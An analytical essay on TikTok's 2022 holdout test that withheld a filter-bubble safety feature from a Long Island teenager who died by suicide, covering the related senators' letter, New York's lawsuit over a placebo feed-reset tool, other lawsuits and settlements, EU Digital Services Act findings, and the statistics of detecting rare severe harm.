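In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok document about the account of a 16-year-old boy from Long Island, New York, who died by suicide in February 2022. In late 2021, TikTok had developed a feature to interrupt repetitive sequences of videos about depression, anxiety, loneliness, self-harm or suicide, which it calls negative-affect filter bubbles. The company withheld the feature from a holdout group of about 10% of its American users, roughly 15 million people. According to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*, the boy's account joined this group on 25 January 2022, 24 days before he died.

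*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings that TikTok spent up to a year testing whether the safer feed reduced use of the app, or "stickiness". The 24ur article adds that the document describes a balance between safety and the ability to measure effects on daily active users and other key figures.

TikTok compiled the document in March 2023, after journalists asked about the case. It covers the 7,563 videos that the boy saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. Of these, 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but didn't break TikTok's rules. Almost 10% broke the rules, mostly those on suicide and self-harm.

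About 5,500 of these videos were allowed, so moderators enforcing the rules would not have removed them. Many would probably do little harm to someone who saw just one among unrelated videos. The danger came at least partly from the repetition, which TikTok's software could detect without knowing anything about the boy's health. By contrast, the software would have to guess the diagnosis of the woman with an eating disorder. TikTok had a feature for detecting such repetition, but according to the company's own review, it didn't work on the boy's account "by design".

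TikTok withheld a new protection from the holdout group, which kept the kind of feed that everyone had had until then. Some reports describe this, less precisely, as removing a protection. The distinction matters for judging the company's intentions, though it made no difference to what the boy saw.

### Would the feature have helped him?

The document shows what the boy watched and that his account lacked the feature. As Biometric Update points out, this doesn't by itself prove that TikTok caused his death. WSHU's *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (2026) reports a US senator's view that the missing feature could have been a factor, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that. To support a stronger claim, we would need to know how much the feature reduced such videos for similar users, and how much that reduction affected them.

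One death in such a large group can't answer this. At a rate of 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the American average, about 2,100 people in a group of 15 million would die by suicide in a year even if TikTok had no effect on any of them. But if the test had lasted a full year and TikTok could have matched accounts to death records, comparing the whole group with the other 135 million users would have had an 80% chance of detecting an increase in suicides of between 6% and 7%. Matching accounts to death records would be difficult and intrusive. But TikTok used this experiment, which was far larger than any outside researcher could run, to measure engagement, and it could also have surveyed random samples of both groups about their mental health.

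A holdout group is still a good way to find out whether a safety feature works, and TikTok couldn't have known beforehand that this one did. It might have been useless or replaced comforting videos with worse ones. The stronger objections are to the size of the group, the length of the test and what TikTok measured.

TikTok could have measured engagement with a holdout group much smaller than 15 million people. If daily viewing time has a standard deviation of 90 minutes, which is a guess, comparing 15 million users with 135 million could detect a difference of about four seconds a day. Detecting a one-minute difference would take about 130,000 people in each group, so TikTok could have given the feature to more than 99% of the holdout group and still measured the effect on viewing time. It could also have left out minors and set a level of harm at which the test would stop, as medical trials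 often do. After reviewing the boy's case, TikTok recommended a much smaller holdout group and shorter tests.

### The senators' letter and New York's lawsuit

US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok on 19 August 2026. *TikTok's safety experiment* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked 13 questions and wanted answers by 1 September. They requested the full document, the dates of each experiment and the reason for including minors, and asked whether TikTok had ever rejected a safety feature because it might reduce engagement or growth. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that they also cited the case as a reason to pass the Kids Online Safety Act. TikTok had told Bloomberg that it continued to invest significantly in safety and in removing content that broke its rules. That reply doesn't address the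 73% of videos that were within the rules. The 24ur article reports that TikTok didn't give the senators the document, citing ongoing court cases.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the experiment to an existing lawsuit against TikTok on 31 August, and a judge unsealed the new complaint on 7 October. She alleges that TikTok made the app "less safe by design" for users in such tests. Carville and Mekelburg report in *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features* that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests may continue to receive the original version. It denied that this made the platform less safe for them. The holdout group was no less safe than before the test, but if the feature worked, its members were less safe than everybody else.

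### A reset button that didn't reset

The same complaint describes tests of Algo Refresh, a tool that TikTok introduced in March 2023 to let users reset their recommendations. New York alleges that TikTok gave some people a version that appeared to work but didn't change their recommendations as they had asked. According to the complaint, this "placebo" group included more than 19,000 users before the launch, more than 28,000 in April and more than 16,000 in May, although the same person may have been in more than one test. TikTok allegedly compared the group with people whose tool worked, to measure the effect on viewing time and advertising revenue.

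A placebo is scientifically useful here because someone who decides to reset her feed may already intend to watch different things, and a fake reset separates the effect of that intention from the effect of the software. But these users had given TikTok an unusually clear explicit signal, and the company allegedly ignored it while letting them believe their feeds had been reset. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (2026) reports that a TikTok product manager for digital well-being objected at the time that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people control.

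New York also alleges that the working version of the reset lasted only 200 videos, after which the software began using the person's old history again. At the boy's rate of viewing, 200 videos would take less than half a day. A short reset might still help someone who then chooses different videos, since the software would learn from the new behaviour too, but it would help much less if the person watches whatever comes next. TikTok says the complaint mischaracterises how the tool works, and no court has ruled on the claim.

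### Internal documents as evidence

Lawsuits have also exposed some of TikTok's internal tests. In 2024, Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint with redacted passages that reporters could still copy and read. One passage was about a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day. NPR's *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024) reports that in testing, the tool reduced use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager wrote that the tool was meant to improve public trust through media coverage and added, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

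This is a fall of about 1.4%. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, the limits that people set for themselves cut use by 16%, but those limits could block an app, while TikTok's tool only showed a prompt. A company can therefore truthfully say that it offers a time limit, even if the limit hardly changes how long people use the app.

The numbers in such documents are usually more reliable than the conclusions lawyers draw from them. TikTok found that people form a habit after 260 videos, and Kentucky's investigators concluded that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. Their calculation assumes that every video lasts eight seconds (260 × 8 seconds is just under 35 minutes). If the videos averaged 30 seconds, it would take more than two hours. A habit also isn't the same as an addiction. In NPR's *TikTok executives know about app’s effect on teens, lawsuit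 documents allege* (2024), a TikTok spokesman says the complaint uses misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context. The weakness of the addiction calculation gives some support to that defence, but the result for the time-limit tool is harder to dismiss.

NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (2026) describes sworn testimony by TikTok employees. Reagen Maher, who held senior safety roles at TikTok, testified that she argued for months with colleagues who didn't think the harms she reported were severe enough. The documents also show that TikTok avoided surveying users about their ages because it feared having to give the results to the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator.

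Age is an obvious example of relevant information that a recommender system may lack. Here the company had a legal reason not to ask for it, although people usually assume that software lacks such facts because users don't enter them. A law that punishes companies for what they know may therefore encourage them not to find out, unless it also requires them to. TikTok says trial lawyers cherry-picked the material, and no jury has yet heard this testimony.

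### Verdicts, settlements and an inquest

These cases have reached very different stages:

| Case | Stage | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles, 2026 | Jury verdict | The jury found that both companies designed their platforms to be addictive to young users |
| Kentucky school district and TikTok | $8 million settlement | No verdict |
| Alabama and TikTok | Settlement | No verdict |
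| Nearly every US state and Meta | Settlement of up to $18 billion | No verdict |
| New York and TikTok | Awaiting trial | Allegations that TikTok denies |
| European Commission and TikTok | Preliminary findings | The Commission's view before its final decision |

TikTok was a defendant in the Los Angeles case but settled before the trial. Settlements are weak evidence about harm, since a company may pay because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing. The amounts can also be unclear. For the Alabama settlement, NPR gives $100 million, while Carville and Mekelburg report up to $300 million.

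Carville and Mekelburg report that $5.3 billion of Meta's settlement payment depends on whether TikTok and Snap, which runs Snapchat, agree to similar changes and comparable contributions. Meta presumably fears that teenagers would leave a less compulsive Instagram for a more compulsive rival. If so, a company that wants to optimise for a better signal may need its competitors to do the same.

The Los Angeles jury's finding concerns how the companies designed their products. A British inquest addressed a narrower question, the cause of 14-year-old Molly Russell's death in 2017. Before she died, she had seen a large amount of material about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and other sites. In 2022, the coroner concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, and that the material had contributed to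 her death in a more than minimal way.

An official made this formal finding of contribution after hearing evidence about one person, so it carries much more weight than an allegation. But "more than minimal" is a low threshold, and meeting it doesn't mean she would have lived if the software had recommended something else. An inquest also doesn't decide whether a company is legally liable.

### The European Commission on viewing time

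The European Commission has been investigating TikTok since February 2024 under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that the Commission has published three sets of preliminary findings in 2026, on addictive design in February, the protection of minors in July and repetitive recommendations in November. TikTok can reply to each before the Commission decides whether the company has broken the law. The maximum fine is 6% of TikTok's worldwide annual turnover.

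The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the first of these findings, objects to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission says that TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok already collects this data, so it could use it as a warning without asking anyone for a diagnosis. Viewing at two in the morning could mean something different from viewing at four in the afternoon, but a system that only adds up viewing time treats them the same. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Gizmodo.

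According to the November findings in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even content about sadness, isolation or body image. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* says the Commission thinks the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to requests to see less of something, so the "not interested" button may not be enough to change a feed.

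Viewing time can still decide what most people see, even though the button nearly cleared cooking videos from the feed in Kaplan and colleagues' first test. The accounts in that test rejected every cooking video they saw. Suppose that one press of the button counts as much as ten completed videos. An account that presses it every time will quickly stop seeing the topic, but someone who presses it once in a bad moment and then watches twenty similar videos to the end will see more of them.

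The Commission suggests relying more on explicit preferences, making controls easier to find, testing the algorithm regularly and no longer using viewing time to choose recommendations. The last change would be drastic because TikTok's videos start by themselves, so without viewing time the software would depend largely on signals that people give much less often, such as likes. The change would probably help people who stare at videos they don't want, but it would do little for the woman with an eating disorder, who likes videos about fasting. TikTok rejects these findings too, and told Reuters that they are "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

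### Severe harm and small average effects

Randomised trials that change people's feeds have found little sign of large effects on average well-being. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no effect among more than 9,000 people, and hiding toxic posts in a smaller trial seemed, if anything, to make anxiety and depression slightly worse. People can cite these results as evidence that the danger is exaggerated, or the case of the boy on Long Island as evidence that it is serious, but neither kind of evidence refutes the other.

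Suppose that a feed lowers the well-being of 1% of users by a full standard deviation, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the bottom sixth. Suppose that it also raises everyone else's by 0.01 standard deviations. The average change is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 1 = −0.0001

which no realistic trial could distinguish from zero. On a service with 150 million users, 1.5 million people would be much worse off. Even if nobody benefited, the average would fall by only 0.01. The number of people needed in each group is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect, so a trial would need about 160,000 in each to have a good chance of detecting this, unless it recruited only people at higher risk.

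The share of users harmed could be far lower than the 1% in the calculation. We can't estimate it from individual cases, because journalists and lawyers look for people who came to harm. Nobody counts the teenagers who watched similar videos and recovered, or those whose families never learned what they had been watching. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in a single viewing history. A boy who is already depressed may watch more sad videos, which may then deepen his depression, but his history would look much the same if the videos didn't make him worse.

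TikTok could estimate how common such feeds are. Its feature presumably needed software that could recognise distressing videos, so the company could count the accounts where these videos made up more than half of what was watched over two weeks. If one account in 1,000 met that threshold, the holdout group would have included 15,000 such accounts.

To find out whether the feature helped these people, TikTok would have to select accounts by what they watched before the test began. If it selected them by what they watched during the test, the feature would already have changed which accounts qualified, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. After selecting the accounts, TikTok could invite a random sample from each group to a clinical interview and follow up with those who didn't reply.
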